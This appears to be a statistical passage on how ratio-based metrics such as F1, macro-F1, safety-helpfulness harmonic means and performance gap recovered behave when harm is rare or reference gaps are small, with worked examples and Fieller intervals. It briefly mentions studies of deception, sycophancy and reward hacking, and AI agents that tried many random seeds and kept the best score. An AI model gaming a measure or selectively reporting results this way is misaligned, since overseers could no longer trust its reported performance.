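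The delta method also requires differentiability, and the harmonic mean of two rates a and b is not differentiable at (0, 0). It is zero whenever either rate is zero, so its slope along each axis is zero. If it were differentiable at (0, 0), its slope there would be zero in every direction. But when a and b both equal t, the harmonic mean is also t, so its slope along that line is not zero.

Away from the origin, the slopes in a and b are

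$$\frac{2b^2}{(a+b)^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2a^2}{(a+b)^2}.$$

The slopes of the harmonic mean with respect to its two rates, a and b, depend only on the ratio of the rates, however small the rates are. If a = b, both slopes are 0.5. If b = 3a, the slope is 1.125 for a and 0.125 for b. Slopes calculated from estimated rates therefore depend on a ratio of two counts, which is unreliable when the counts are small.

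If both true rates are exactly zero, every count is zero and the estimate is exactly right. The missing slope causes trouble when the rates are small but positive. Doubling both inputs doubles the harmonic mean, so for two samples of size n, multiplying the estimate by n gives

$$n \cdot \frac{2\,(K_1/n)(K_2/n)}{K_1/n + K_2/n} = \frac{2K_1K_2}{K_1+K_2}.$$

When both rates are of order 1/n, this converges in distribution to the harmonic mean of two Poisson counts.

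Suppose a model attempts two dangerous tasks 1,000 times each and succeeds 0.2% of the time on both. The true harmonic mean is 0.2%, or 2 after multiplying by n. The estimate is zero whenever either count is zero, which happens in

$$1-(1-e^{-2})^2 \approx 25\%$$

of evaluations. The average estimate, after multiplying by n, is 1.51 instead of 2. In general, with independent samples of equal size, the average falls short of the true value by a fraction $(1-e^{-\Lambda})/\Lambda$, where Λ is the sum of the two expected counts. This is 25% at Λ = 4 and 2.5% at Λ = 40. The plug-in standard error is also zero whenever either count is, so a quarter of the naive intervals shrink to the single point zero, and coverage is about 75%.

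If only one of two rates is small, their harmonic mean is close to twice the small rate. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.2% and 80% is 0.399%. Its relative error then comes almost entirely from the count of the rare outcome, so more data on the common outcome barely reduces that error.

### F1 in counts

For a detector of harmful outputs, let TP be the number of harmful outputs it flags, FP the number of harmless outputs it flags, and FN the number of harmful outputs it misses. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN). Putting these into the harmonic mean and simplifying gives

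$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

Harmless outputs that the detector correctly leaves alone don't appear in the formula. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use this to rewrite F1 in terms of a single conditional rate. Let v = TP + FP + FN be the number of relevant outputs, meaning those that are harmful, flagged or both, and let F* be the probability that a relevant output is a true positive. Given v, TP is binomial with v trials and probability F*, and

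$$F_1 = \frac{2F^*}{1+F^*}.$$

The delta method then gives a standard error of about

$$(2-F_1)\sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)}{2v}}.$$

The effective sample size is therefore v, the number of true positives, false positives and misses, rather than the total n. In one of Lam and colleagues' examples, a language model looks for suggestions in 833 forum sentences, with 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 misses. The F1 is 0.740 with a standard error of 0.034, and both depend only on those 131 sentences. Another 10,000 correctly ignored sentences would change neither figure.

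The choice of positive class matters for the same reason. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Chinese-language models, treats "unsafe" as the positive class. If harm were rare and an evaluator treated "safe" as the positive class instead, almost any detector that seldom raised false alarms would have an F1 close to 1.

### The discontinuity at (0, 0, 0)

Dividing TP, FP and FN by n turns them into shares of all outputs and leaves F1 unchanged. As these shares approach zero, the limit of F1 depends on their proportions. F1 stays at 1 if there are only true positives, at 0 if there are only false positives, and at 0.5 if the three shares are equal. So no value assigned to F1 when all three shares are zero can make it continuous there.

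This is consistent with the earlier proof. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is continuous as a function of precision and recall, but precision and recall are not continuous functions of the three shares. On the first path, precision and recall both stay at 1 all the way to the origin, so they never approach (0, 0) and their harmonic mean stays at 1.

F1 has only this one discontinuity because it is at most twice the smaller of precision and recall. If some outputs are harmful but the detector flags nothing, precision is 0/0, and nearby points can have any precision between 0 and 1. Recall is close to zero at those points, however, so F1 approaches zero. If no outputs are harmful but the detector flags some, recall is 0/0 and precision is close to zero at nearby points, so F1 again approaches zero. Near the point where all three shares are zero, neither precision nor recall has to be close to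 zero, so the bound doesn't force F1 towards zero.

As with a ratio of counts, the discontinuity disappears if the evaluator uses whole-number counts instead of shares and assigns F1 a value at (0, 0, 0). F1 then has a limit distribution when the counts are approximately Poisson. That distribution includes the assigned value, with a probability equal to the chance that all three counts are zero.

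### A harm classifier on 1,000 outputs

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, F1 is 0/0 if every output is harmless and unflagged. The chance of this is

$$(0.999 \times 0.9995)^{1000} \approx 22\%.$$

The classifier's recall doesn't affect this figure, because every harmful output counts as either a true positive or a miss. Recall does affect the other outcomes. If it is 80%, the true F1 is 0.70, and evaluations divide as follows:

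| Outcome | Estimated F1 | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant outputs | 0/0 | 22% |
| Relevant outputs, but no true positives | 0 | 23% |
| True positives and no errors | 1 | 27% |
| True positives and errors | Between 0 and 1 | 28% |

The expected number of relevant outputs is only 1.5. When the estimate is 0 or 1, the standard error is zero and the naive interval is a single point that excludes 0.70. When F1 is undefined, there is no interval. These cases limit coverage to at most 28%.

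The delta method fails more severely here than for a harmonic mean of two directly measured rates. The slopes of the harmonic mean are never above 2. The slope of F1 in the true-positive share is

$$\frac{2(\text{FP}+\text{FN})}{(2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN})^2},$$

with all three entered as shares. In this example it is about 265, so one extra true positive in 1,000 outputs would move the straight-line approximation by 0.26. The slope grows without limit as the shares shrink.

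### What software returns for 0/0

scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used Python library for machine learning, returns 0 by default when there are no true positives, false positives or misses, and issues a warning. Its `zero_division` setting lets the user choose 0, 1 or "not a number" instead. scikit-learn's *Version 1.3* (2023) introduced the last option, which leaves undefined scores out of averages.

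An older edition of the scikit-learn documentation defined F1 using precision and recall, and the current one uses counts. If a detector flags nothing and misses three harmful outputs, precision is 0/0, so a program that computes F1 from precision needs a rule for that case, whereas the count formula gives 0. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.4* list the change to a formula without precision and recall as a fix for wrong values in some cases of division by zero.

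In the harm-classifier example, the true F1 is 0.70. The average score over many evaluations would be 0.46 if the software returned 0 for 0/0, 0.68 if it returned 1, and 0.59 if it left out the evaluations that gave 0/0. Returning 1 comes closest, but only because the classifier is fairly good. For a classifier with zero recall, the true F1 would be 0, and returning 1 would raise the average to 0.22.

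### Averages over folds

Averaging can produce the same problem even when the whole dataset contains plenty of harmful outputs. In cross-validation, a researcher splits a dataset into parts, called folds, and for each fold trains a classifier on the other folds and tests it on that one. If harm is rare, a fold may contain only a handful of harmful examples.

*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) compares ways of computing F1 across cross-validation folds. In one of its text-classification examples, each of four folds contained four positives. The classifier made no false positives and found two positives in the first fold, none in the second, and all four in each of the others. Precision in the second fold was therefore 0/0. Counting that fold's F1 as zero gave an average of 67%, and skipping the fold gave 89%. Adding up the counts over all four folds and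 computing F1 once gave 77%.

They simulated dividing 1,000 cases into ten folds a million times, with the true F1 set to 80%. When positives were few, averaging the folds' F1 scores gave a result that was too low if undefined folds counted as zero and too high if they were skipped. Pooling the counts from all folds was the most reliable method, with almost no bias. F1 rises most steeply when there are few true positives, so losing one by chance lowers a fold's score by more than gaining one raises it. Pooled counts are large enough to avoid that steep region.

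Forman and Scholz justify the value of zero by arguing that F1 approaches zero wherever precision or recall is undefined. This is true for the fold above, because it contains four misses. The argument fails when there are no positives and no flags, because F1 can then approach any value between 0 and 1.

Software may not show which method it uses. At the time of the study, one interface of the machine-learning package WEKA calculated F1 from pooled counts by default, while another averaged the F1 scores across folds, so a researcher could get two different scores for the same classifier.

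### Averages over harm categories

Researchers often score safety classifiers by **macro-F1**, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for separate categories. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, uses it to give every category equal weight. A category with hardly any harmful outputs can therefore move the average as much as one with thousands.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports macro-F1 over seven harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.556, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model, scored 0.500. The test set was balanced, so empty categories don't affect these scores. But suppose an evaluator adds an eighth category in which the sample happens to contain no harmful outputs. DistilBERT flags nothing, and Llama Guard makes one false positive. Llama Guard's F1 for that category is 0 under any convention,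 while DistilBERT's is undefined (0/0).

| Value given to 0/0 | Llama Guard 3 8B | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.487 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.563 |
| Left out of the average | 0.487 | 0.500 |

One false positive reverses the ranking under the second and third conventions. Under the first, it does not lower Llama Guard's score, because flagging a harmless output and correctly flagging nothing both score 0.

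Leaving out categories can also make two systems' averages cover different categories. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on multilingual moderation, prints a dash where a system doesn't support a category or the data contain no positives. In one of its tables, Google's Model Armor has scores for two of ten categories and OpenAI's Moderation API has scores for four. Averaging the printed scores gives 46.3% for Model Armor and 75.7% for the Moderation API, but in the only category where both have a score, the figures are 46.3% and 56.4%. Most of the 29-point gap between the averages therefore comes from comparing different categories.

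It is safer to choose the categories from the human labels alone, so that a classifier's predictions don't affect which ones are included. If a category has no harmful outputs, the evaluator can leave it out for every classifier and report false positives in it separately. Pooling the counts over categories, which scikit-learn calls micro-averaging, also avoids most zero denominators. But unlike pooling over folds, which still estimates the full dataset's F1, it gives a different metric in which the common harms dominate.

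### Safety and helpfulness

When developers combine a safe-response rate and a compliance rate in a harmonic mean, rare harm puts the safe-response rate near 1. The harmonic mean is smooth there, but the score barely changes when the failure rate does.

With compliance at 80%, a failure rate of 0.1% gives a harmonic mean of 0.888. A failure rate of 1%, ten times as many harmful responses, gives 0.885. Raising compliance from 80% to 80.6% would cancel the difference.

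Sampling error in the compliance rate can hide such a change. With 1,000 compliance prompts, it contributes about 0.008 to the standard error of the score, more than twice the change caused by the tenfold rise in harm. Even if the evaluator knew both models' failure rates exactly, they would need about 36,000 compliance prompts per model for a difference of that size to reach 1.96 standard errors. But an exact test on the failure counts from 1,000 harmful prompts per model would detect the difference in failure rates about 75% of the time.

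A naive interval for the score can still have close to 95% coverage because the score depends so little on the rare failures. When only one failure is expected, the failure count isn't approximately normal, but it contributes little to the total error. Most of the error comes from the compliance count, which is large enough to be approximately normal.

This stops working if unwarranted refusals are rare as well. When both component scores are near 1, the harmonic mean has a slope of about 0.5 in each, so it is roughly one minus the average of the failure rate and the refusal rate. If the expected number of errors is 1 in each test, there is a 13.5% chance of seeing no errors in either, in which case the score is exactly 1 and the naive interval has zero width.

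*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* uses the harmonic mean because it is low when one input is low. This works only if higher is better for every input, so the paper converts over-refusal into compliance. Without the conversion, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, because its safe-response and over-refusal rates would both be 100%.

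With the conversion, the harmonic mean penalises a model that refuses everything or answers everything. But it is a poor guide to differences in safety among models that are all fairly safe, as the paper's results show. The table compares two ways of training the same small model, a standard reinforcement-learning method (GRPO) and the paper's modified version (IFPO). The paper's full score also includes average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, which the last column leaves out.

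| Method | Safe responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Three-part score | Safety and compliance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.08% | 4.42% | 76.49% | 89.21 | 97.30 |
| IFPO | 98.87% | 6.00% | 79.06% | 89.82 | 96.37 |

GRPO did slightly better than IFPO on safety and over-refusal, but IFPO has the higher three-part score because its reasoning accuracy is higher. Near IFPO's results, changing reasoning accuracy by one percentage point changes the score by 0.43, while changing safety by one point changes it by 0.28. Doubling IFPO's rate of unsafe responses from 1.13% to 2.26% would lower its score by only 0.3.

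The safety input is an equally weighted average of five benchmarks. IFPO's 100% on one of them is based on only 100 prompts. A true failure rate of 3% would produce a score of 100% about 5% of the time, yet replacing the 100% with 97% would lower the three-part score by less than 0.2.

An ordinary average is also insensitive to rare failures. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging language models, averages the refusal rate on 749 harmful prompts with the non-refusal rate on 940 benign ones. This score has a simple standard error and doesn't divide by an estimated quantity. But with a non-refusal rate of 80%, raising the failure rate on harmful prompts from 0.1% to 1% lowers the score only from 89.95 to 89.5. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) argue in a review of the F-measure that the harmonic mean has little theoretical justification. When harm is rare, reporting the failure count alongside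 the score matters more than the choice of average.

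## Normalised scores when the reference gap is small

A normalised score divides by the difference between two measured scores. That difference can be close to zero, or negative, even when both scores are large and well measured.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using weak models supervising strong ones as a stand-in. For this it introduced performance gap recovered (PGR), which is $(x-b)/(r-b)$, where b is the weak model's score, x is the score of the student (the strong model trained on the weak model's labels), and r is the strong reference score. The numerator is the gain. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest weak model and the largest strong one, training on the weak labels alone gave a median PGR of about 25%. Adding a training term that rewarded the strong model for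 confidence in its own answers raised the median to nearly 80%.

PGR can fall below 0 or above 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, so its PGR was negative. A negative value can also mean that the strong reference scored below the baseline. If the student scores below the baseline too, PGR is positive. For example, a student one point below the baseline and a reference two points below it give 0.5, the same as a student that recovers half of a positive gap. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the metric "invalid" when the weak model beats the strong reference, and for one pair of models it leaves PGR blank on two of four benchmarks.

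### A baseline in both halves

The baseline score b appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the weak model happens to do badly on the test sample, the gain and the gap both come out too large. Suppose the three scores come from separate samples and each has standard error s. The gain and the gap then each have variance 2s², and their covariance is s², the variance of the baseline, so their correlation is 0.5. Writing R for PGR, the delta method gives

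$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{s}{r-b}\sqrt{2-2R+2R^2}.$$

The −2R term comes from the covariance. Leaving it out would make the standard error 39% too large at R = 0.75 and too small when R is negative.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, define PGR with expected errors, averaged over random training sets as well as test examples. An interval that accounts only for the test sample applies only to the three models as trained, and retraining them could change all three scores.

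Their analysis also suggests why small gaps arise. In their mathematical model of training, the weak model's error from noisy labels is proportional to 1/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of labelled examples and d is the number of dimensions that the weak model's features occupy. With d = 200, raising n from 401 to 2,201 cuts this error to a tenth, which leaves a smaller gap to recover.

### When the gap is as small as its standard error

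For any fixed gap other than zero, enough test items will eventually make the standard error small by comparison, and the delta method works. An evaluator whose gap is only one or two standard errors wide needs a different approximation. As with rare failures, it comes from a sequence that keeps the awkward feature in place. Let the true gain be $h/\sqrt{n}$ and the true gap $k/\sqrt{n}$, so that both stay the same size relative to their standard errors as n grows. Multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, the estimated gain and gap converge jointly to two correlated normal variables G and D with means h and k. The $\sqrt{n}$ factors cancel in the ratio, so

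$$\widehat{\text{PGR}} \xrightarrow{d} \frac{G}{D}.$$

This is the "jump without an atom" case. The continuous mapping theorem applies because D equals zero with probability zero, unlike when the denominator is a rare failure count.

The limiting distribution exists, but it isn't normal. The ratio exceeds a large value t in absolute size when D falls within |G|/t of zero. The density of D is nearly flat that close to zero, so this probability is roughly proportional to 1/t. Tails that heavy leave the distribution with no mean. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, attribute the difficulty with intervals for ratios to this lack of finite moments. It also prevents the average PGR from converging as more such evaluations are included.

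Suppose the true scores are 60% for the baseline, 63% for the student and 64% for the reference, each with a standard error of two percentage points. The true PGR is 0.75. The reference will score below the baseline in about 8% of evaluations. Across all evaluations, the estimated PGR will lie outside the range from 0 to 1 in about 48%, beyond ±10 in about 2%, and beyond ±100 in about 0.2%.

If the three models are equally good, there is no gap to recover, but the shared baseline makes the distribution of PGR estimates symmetric around 0.5. This is because swapping the measured scores of the baseline and the reference turns an estimate into one minus that estimate, and both orders are equally likely. The limiting distribution is a Cauchy distribution centred on 0.5, with a middle 95% that runs from −10.5 to 11.5. A researcher who tested three equally good models on many tasks would therefore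 find a median PGR of about 0.5, and might conclude that weak supervision typically recovers half the gap.

Burns and colleagues took medians across tasks, which protects against a few extreme values but not against this artefact. The artefact can't explain the rise from 25% to nearly 80%, because both training methods used the same weak model and reference, and with no gaps between those two, both medians would have been near 50%. It is a bigger concern for pairs of models that are close in ability.

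### Exact ties

Real scores come from whole-number counts, so two reference systems can tie, and computing the normalised score then means dividing by zero. Two systems with true pass rates of 50% tie about 5.6% of the time if each takes 100 separate items, and about 0.56% of the time with 10,000. The probability of a tie falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is zero in the normal limit.

If both systems are tested on the same items, only the items they disagree on affect the gap. Two systems that disagree on ten items, with each equally likely to be right on any of them, will tie about 25% of the time, even if the full test has thousands of items.

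When failures are rare, the estimated reference gap again has an atom at zero. Suppose a normalised score measures how far a safety technique moves a model's failure rate from that of an untreated baseline towards that of a safer reference. If the expected failure counts are 4 for the baseline and 2 for the reference, the observed counts tie in about 12% of evaluations, leaving the score undefined. This share stays the same for any large n if the expected counts stay fixed, so a ratio of normals is the wrong approximation here.

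### Fieller's interval

Edgar Fieller's method avoids dividing by the estimated gap. It tests every possible value of PGR and keeps those that the test doesn't reject.

Suppose the true PGR is γ. Then the true gain equals γ times the true gap, so

$$(\hat{x}-\hat{b}) - \gamma(\hat{r}-\hat{b}) = \hat{x} - \gamma\hat{r} - (1-\gamma)\hat{b}$$

has mean zero. For a given γ, this is a weighted sum of three scores. If the scores are approximately normal, the sum is too, however small the gap is. With independent scores, its variance is s²(1 + γ² + (1 − γ)²). The 95% confidence set contains every γ for which the sum is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The true PGR fails this test in only 5% of evaluations, so the set has 95% coverage.

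To find the set without testing each value separately, write A for the estimated gain, B for the estimated gap, V_A and V_B for their variances, C for their covariance and z for 1.96. Squaring the condition and collecting powers of γ gives

$$(B^2 - z^2V_B)\,\gamma^2 - 2(AB - z^2C)\,\gamma + (A^2 - z^2V_A) \le 0.$$

*Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* (2025) gives the same quadratic but replaces 1.96 with a percentile of the t-distribution to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances.

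Fieller's method gives a bounded interval only when the coefficient of γ² is positive. This happens exactly when the estimated gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which makes it statistically significant at the 5% level.

Lye and Hirschberg describe a plot that makes the other shapes easier to see. It shows A − γB against γ as a straight line with a 95% band, and the confidence set is every γ at which the band contains zero. If the gap is significant, the line is steep enough that the whole band is above zero at one extreme and below it at the other, so the set is a bounded interval. If the gap isn't significant, the band widens faster than the line moves away from zero, so it contains zero at both extremes. The set is then two outer rays if the band excludes zero somewhere in the middle, and the whole line if it doesn't.

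Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.02, roughly what 400 items give at a score of 80%. The gap then has a standard error of 0.028, and the interval is bounded only if the estimated gap exceeds 0.055. For a gain of 0.15 and a gap of 0.20, the condition is

$$0.0369\,\gamma^2 - 0.0569\,\gamma + 0.0194 \le 0,$$

which holds from about 0.51 to 1.03. For a gain of 0.03 and a gap of 0.04, it is

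$$-0.0015\,\gamma^2 + 0.0007\,\gamma - 0.0022 \le 0,$$

which holds for every γ. The table adds two more cases and the delta-method intervals.

| Gain | Gap | Estimated PGR | Fieller's set | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.03 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.08 to 1.08 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 | The whole line | −0.50 to 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.50 | Below −4.41 or above 1.07 | −0.52 to 5.52 |

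With a gap of 0.20, about seven standard errors, the delta method and Fieller's method nearly agree. With a gap of 0.10, they can lead to different conclusions. The delta-method interval excludes zero, which suggests that the student improved on its supervisor, but the gain of 0.05 is only 1.8 standard errors and isn't significant by itself. Fieller's set contains zero exactly when the gain isn't significant, so it can't contradict a direct comparison of the two models in this way. It also contains 1 exactly when the student and the reference don't differ significantly.

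The confidence set is unbounded in both cases with a gap of 0.04. With a gain of 0.03, no value of PGR conflicts with the data, so the delta method's interval of −0.50 to 2.00 is much too narrow. With a gain of 0.10, the student is clearly better than both the baseline and the reference, but the sign of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is positive, the student recovered more than all of it. If the reference is actually worse than the baseline, PGR is a large negative number. The delta method's interval includes 0 and 1, so it fails to rule out that the student only matches the baseline or the reference.

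*Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* summarises earlier work by Hirschberg and Lye, which found that the delta-method and Fieller intervals can be similar even with an imprecise denominator if the ratio has the same sign as the correlation between numerator and denominator. The shared baseline makes that correlation positive, so the delta method does relatively well for positive PGRs and worse when a student falls below its supervisor. For example, with a gain of −0.05 and a gap of 0.10, the delta method gives −1.23 to 0.23 and Fieller's method gives −1.93 to 0.04.

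If all three models take the same items, their scores are correlated. The evaluator can then compute x − γr − (1 − γ)b for each item and calculate the standard error of the average, which accounts for all the covariances.

An unbounded set is inconvenient to publish, but a method that always gives a bounded interval can't keep its coverage if the true gap may be arbitrarily close to zero. Fieller's method needs approximately normal scores, so its 95% coverage isn't reliable when one model has four failures and another has two.

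### Fixed ceilings and geometric means

An evaluator can avoid estimating the upper reference by fixing it at a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this when they had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems such as deception and sycophancy. On each benchmark, they measured the "closed fraction",

$$\frac{x-b}{1-b} = 1-\frac{1-x}{1-b},$$

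where b is the untrained model's score and x the trained model's. On a pass/fail benchmark, 1 − b is the untrained model's failure rate, so the closed fraction is the relative risk reduction described earlier. Its denominator can't be negative, but it is zero if the untrained model never fails.

Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using only benchmarks with a baseline score below 0.9 and at least 25 samples. They counted each underlying scenario as one sample, so variants generated from one template didn't inflate the count. A pass/fail benchmark at both limits would have only 2.5 expected failures, and a 7% chance of having none if the baseline test were repeated. The average benchmark had about 200 examples, so the same failure rate would give 20 expected failures.

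Their overall score for a method is the geometric mean of its closed fractions on three to five benchmarks, which for k benchmarks is the k-th root of the product of those fractions. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The overall score is zero if any benchmark is at or below its baseline, so a method has to improve on every benchmark, but the score is also very sensitive to noise in the weakest one.

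Suppose a method truly closes 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and 5% on a fourth, so its geometric mean is 0.40. If the fourth estimate has a standard error of 0.05 and the others are exact, the overall score is zero in 16% of evaluations. When the fourth estimate is one standard error too high, the score is 0.48. The delta method uses a linear approximation, which is inaccurate here because the slope of the geometric mean grows without limit as an input approaches zero. Its interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.20 to 0.60 and excludes zero.

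A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an idea had no effect or that it improved every benchmark except one. Human researchers contributed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and for three of these, no human idea that passed a check on general capabilities scored above zero.

### Scaling between the best and worst model

**Min-max scaling** takes both references from the models under comparison:

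$$\frac{x_i - \min_j x_j}{\max_j x_j - \min_j x_j}.$$

Because the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, each model's score depends on which others the evaluator includes. If the models range from 80% to 95%, a model at 90% scores 0.67. Adding a model at 50% raises the 90% model's score to 0.89.

Both endpoints of min-max scaling are estimates, and chance tends to push them apart. If five models are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors, the highest and lowest scores still differ by 2.3 standard errors on average, and with ten models by 3.1. The scaling stretches this noise over the full range from 0 to 1. Fieller's method can't correct this if the evaluator treats the observed best and worst models as fixed references. Even among five equally good models, the difference between those two passes an ordinary two-model significance test about 29% of the time.

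When models tie for first or last place, the maximum or minimum is not differentiable, so the delta method gives no valid standard error, even if the range is large. A bootstrap can also mislead when one model clearly leads, because that model scores 1 in nearly every resample. Its interval is then [1, 1], which reflects only that it ranks first.

When failures are rare, the range is often zero. Suppose five models each have a failure rate of 0.0002 and take separate samples of 1,000 prompts, so the expected number of failures across all five is 1. In 37% of evaluations no model fails, and every normalised score is 0/0. In another 37%, exactly one failure occurs. If higher scores mean safer models, the model that failed gets 0 and the other four get 1, although all five are equally safe.

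Combining min-max scores with a geometric mean makes this worse, because the lowest model on any sub-score gets exactly zero on it and therefore zero overall. If five equally good models take four independent benchmarks, each model has a 59% chance of coming last on at least one. On average, about three of the five score zero overall by chance alone.

### Leaving out small gaps

Many researchers leave out small gaps. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied weak-to-strong training on 25 datasets and dropped four because all three models scored above 0.999. Each score was the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one, so the gaps were smaller than 0.001 and PGR would have been almost pure noise. On the other 21 datasets every PGR was positive, but some variants of the method gave PGRs so low that EleutherAI cut them off one of its graphs.

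Screening on the estimated gap introduces selection, because a small gap is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its estimate. In the earlier example, the true gain is 0.03, the true gap is 0.04, and each score has a standard error of 0.02. If an evaluator reports PGR only when the gap is significant, about 29% of evaluations pass, and their estimated gaps average 0.073, nearly twice the true gap. The shared baseline also inflates the estimated gains, but their average excess is only half as large, so the reported PGR averages about 0.64 instead of 0.75.

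Among the evaluations that pass the screen, Fieller's interval contains the true PGR about 94% of the time here, so screening reduces coverage only slightly. The reduction is larger when the true gain is zero and the true gap is very close to zero. Only about 5% of evaluations pass in that case, and the interval contains the true PGR in about 81% of those. The nominal 95% coverage applies to all evaluations, including the ones with unbounded sets that the evaluator didn't report.

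A one-sided screen, which leaves PGR blank only when the baseline beats the reference, is weaker because half of all tasks with no true gap will pass. If the student is also equally good, the median PGR on the tasks that pass will still be 0.5.

Choosing the models before the main experiment avoids this selection if the evaluator measures the gap again on new test items. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the pair of models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which reported the PGRs of 0.23 for humans and 0.97 for AI agents, partly because the performance gap between them was substantial. However, a large gap doesn't remove selection in the numerator. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own headline scores, each the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally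 good and had independent normal errors, the best score would be more than 2.5 standard errors too high on average.

Two training methods that share the same references can be ranked without estimating the gap. Their PGRs differ by (x₁ − x₂)/(r − b), so if the gap is positive, the method with the higher raw score has the higher PGR. In EleutherAI's comparison of two training losses, the loss that rewards confidence did better on 16 of 21 datasets, a count that doesn't depend on the size of any gap. Paired tests of the size of the improvement gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the evidence for a typical benefit was weak.

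Raw scores also remain usable when PGR isn't. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses test accuracy for its main results, on the grounds that variations in PGR between weak models "do not provide meaningful insights". When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, they reported a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That gain would be a PGR of 0.025 if the gap were 20 points, but 0.5 if the gap were one point.

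## Why no bounded interval for a ratio is always valid

Methods other than Fieller's can also give an unbounded set. If the denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero, a method that always gives a bounded interval has no guaranteed coverage at all, whether or not it relies on the normal approximation.

### One pair of rates, or all of them

Write $c_n(p_1, p_2)$ for an interval's coverage when two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂ and each produces n outputs. The delta method guarantees that

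$$c_n(p_1,p_2) \to 0.95 \quad \text{for each fixed pair of rates between 0 and 1.}$$

This is **pointwise validity**. **Uniform validity** is a stronger property:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\; \inf_{p_1,p_2}\, c_n(p_1,p_2) \ge 0.95.$$

Uniform validity requires the lowest coverage over all allowed pairs of rates to reach 95% in the limit, so one sample size can bring coverage close to 95% or higher for every pair. With pointwise validity, the sample size needed can depend on the rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. For example, an evaluator needs 44 outputs to bring the chance of a zero denominator below 1% if p₂ is 0.1, about 4,600 if it is 0.001 and about 460,000 if it is 0.00001.

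No sample size is large enough for every p₂. For any n, a failure rate of p₂ = 0.01/n produces no failures in 99% of evaluations, and the delta method gives no interval for those. If they count as misses, the method's coverage is at most 1%, and it approaches zero as p₂ gets smaller.

Zero counts are not the only problem. Kasy (2015), in *Uniformity and the delta method*, shows that the straight-line approximation itself fails near a zero denominator, even for continuous measurements. For the function 1/t, the error of the approximation, relative to the change that the line predicts, is

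$$\left|\frac{t-m}{t}\right|,$$

where m is the true value and t the estimate. For a failure count, this is |K − λ|/K. With 100 expected failures and 90 observed, the error is 11% of the predicted change. With 4 expected and 1 observed, it is 300%. A larger sample reduces the error for any fixed rate, but there is always a smaller rate at which the error is still large.

The continuous mapping theorem has the same limitation. Kasy proves a uniform version for convergence in probability, but it requires the function to be uniformly continuous. Inputs that are close enough together must have similar outputs, with the same threshold for "close enough" everywhere. The function 1/x is continuous above zero but not uniformly continuous, because as n grows, 1/n and 2/n get closer together while their reciprocals, n and n/2, move further apart.

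Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, add a third standard, **non-asymptotic validity**, which requires coverage of at least 95% at every n and for every allowed distribution. They show that even for a single failure rate, no interval can meet this standard and also have coverage that tends uniformly to exactly 95%. When the failure rate p is tiny, nearly every evaluation records no failures and gives the same interval, so coverage is close to 100% if that interval contains p and close to 0% if it doesn't. A valid interval must therefore have coverage close to 100% for such p. Requiring validity makes the interval for a single rate somewhat wider, but it can make the interval for a ratio infinitely wide.

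### The impossibility argument

Suppose two models each produce n outputs, and we count each model's failures. There are only (n + 1)² possible pairs of counts, so if a method gives a bounded interval for every pair, one of those intervals has the highest upper limit, U. If the true ratio is above U, none of the intervals contains it, and coverage is zero.

For the log-scale interval with one half added to each count, U is about 32,000 when n is 1,000. Failure rates of 50% and 0.001% have a ratio of 50,000, so the interval can never contain it. Coverage is close to zero even at much smaller ratios, such as the true ratio of 1,300 in the earlier example.

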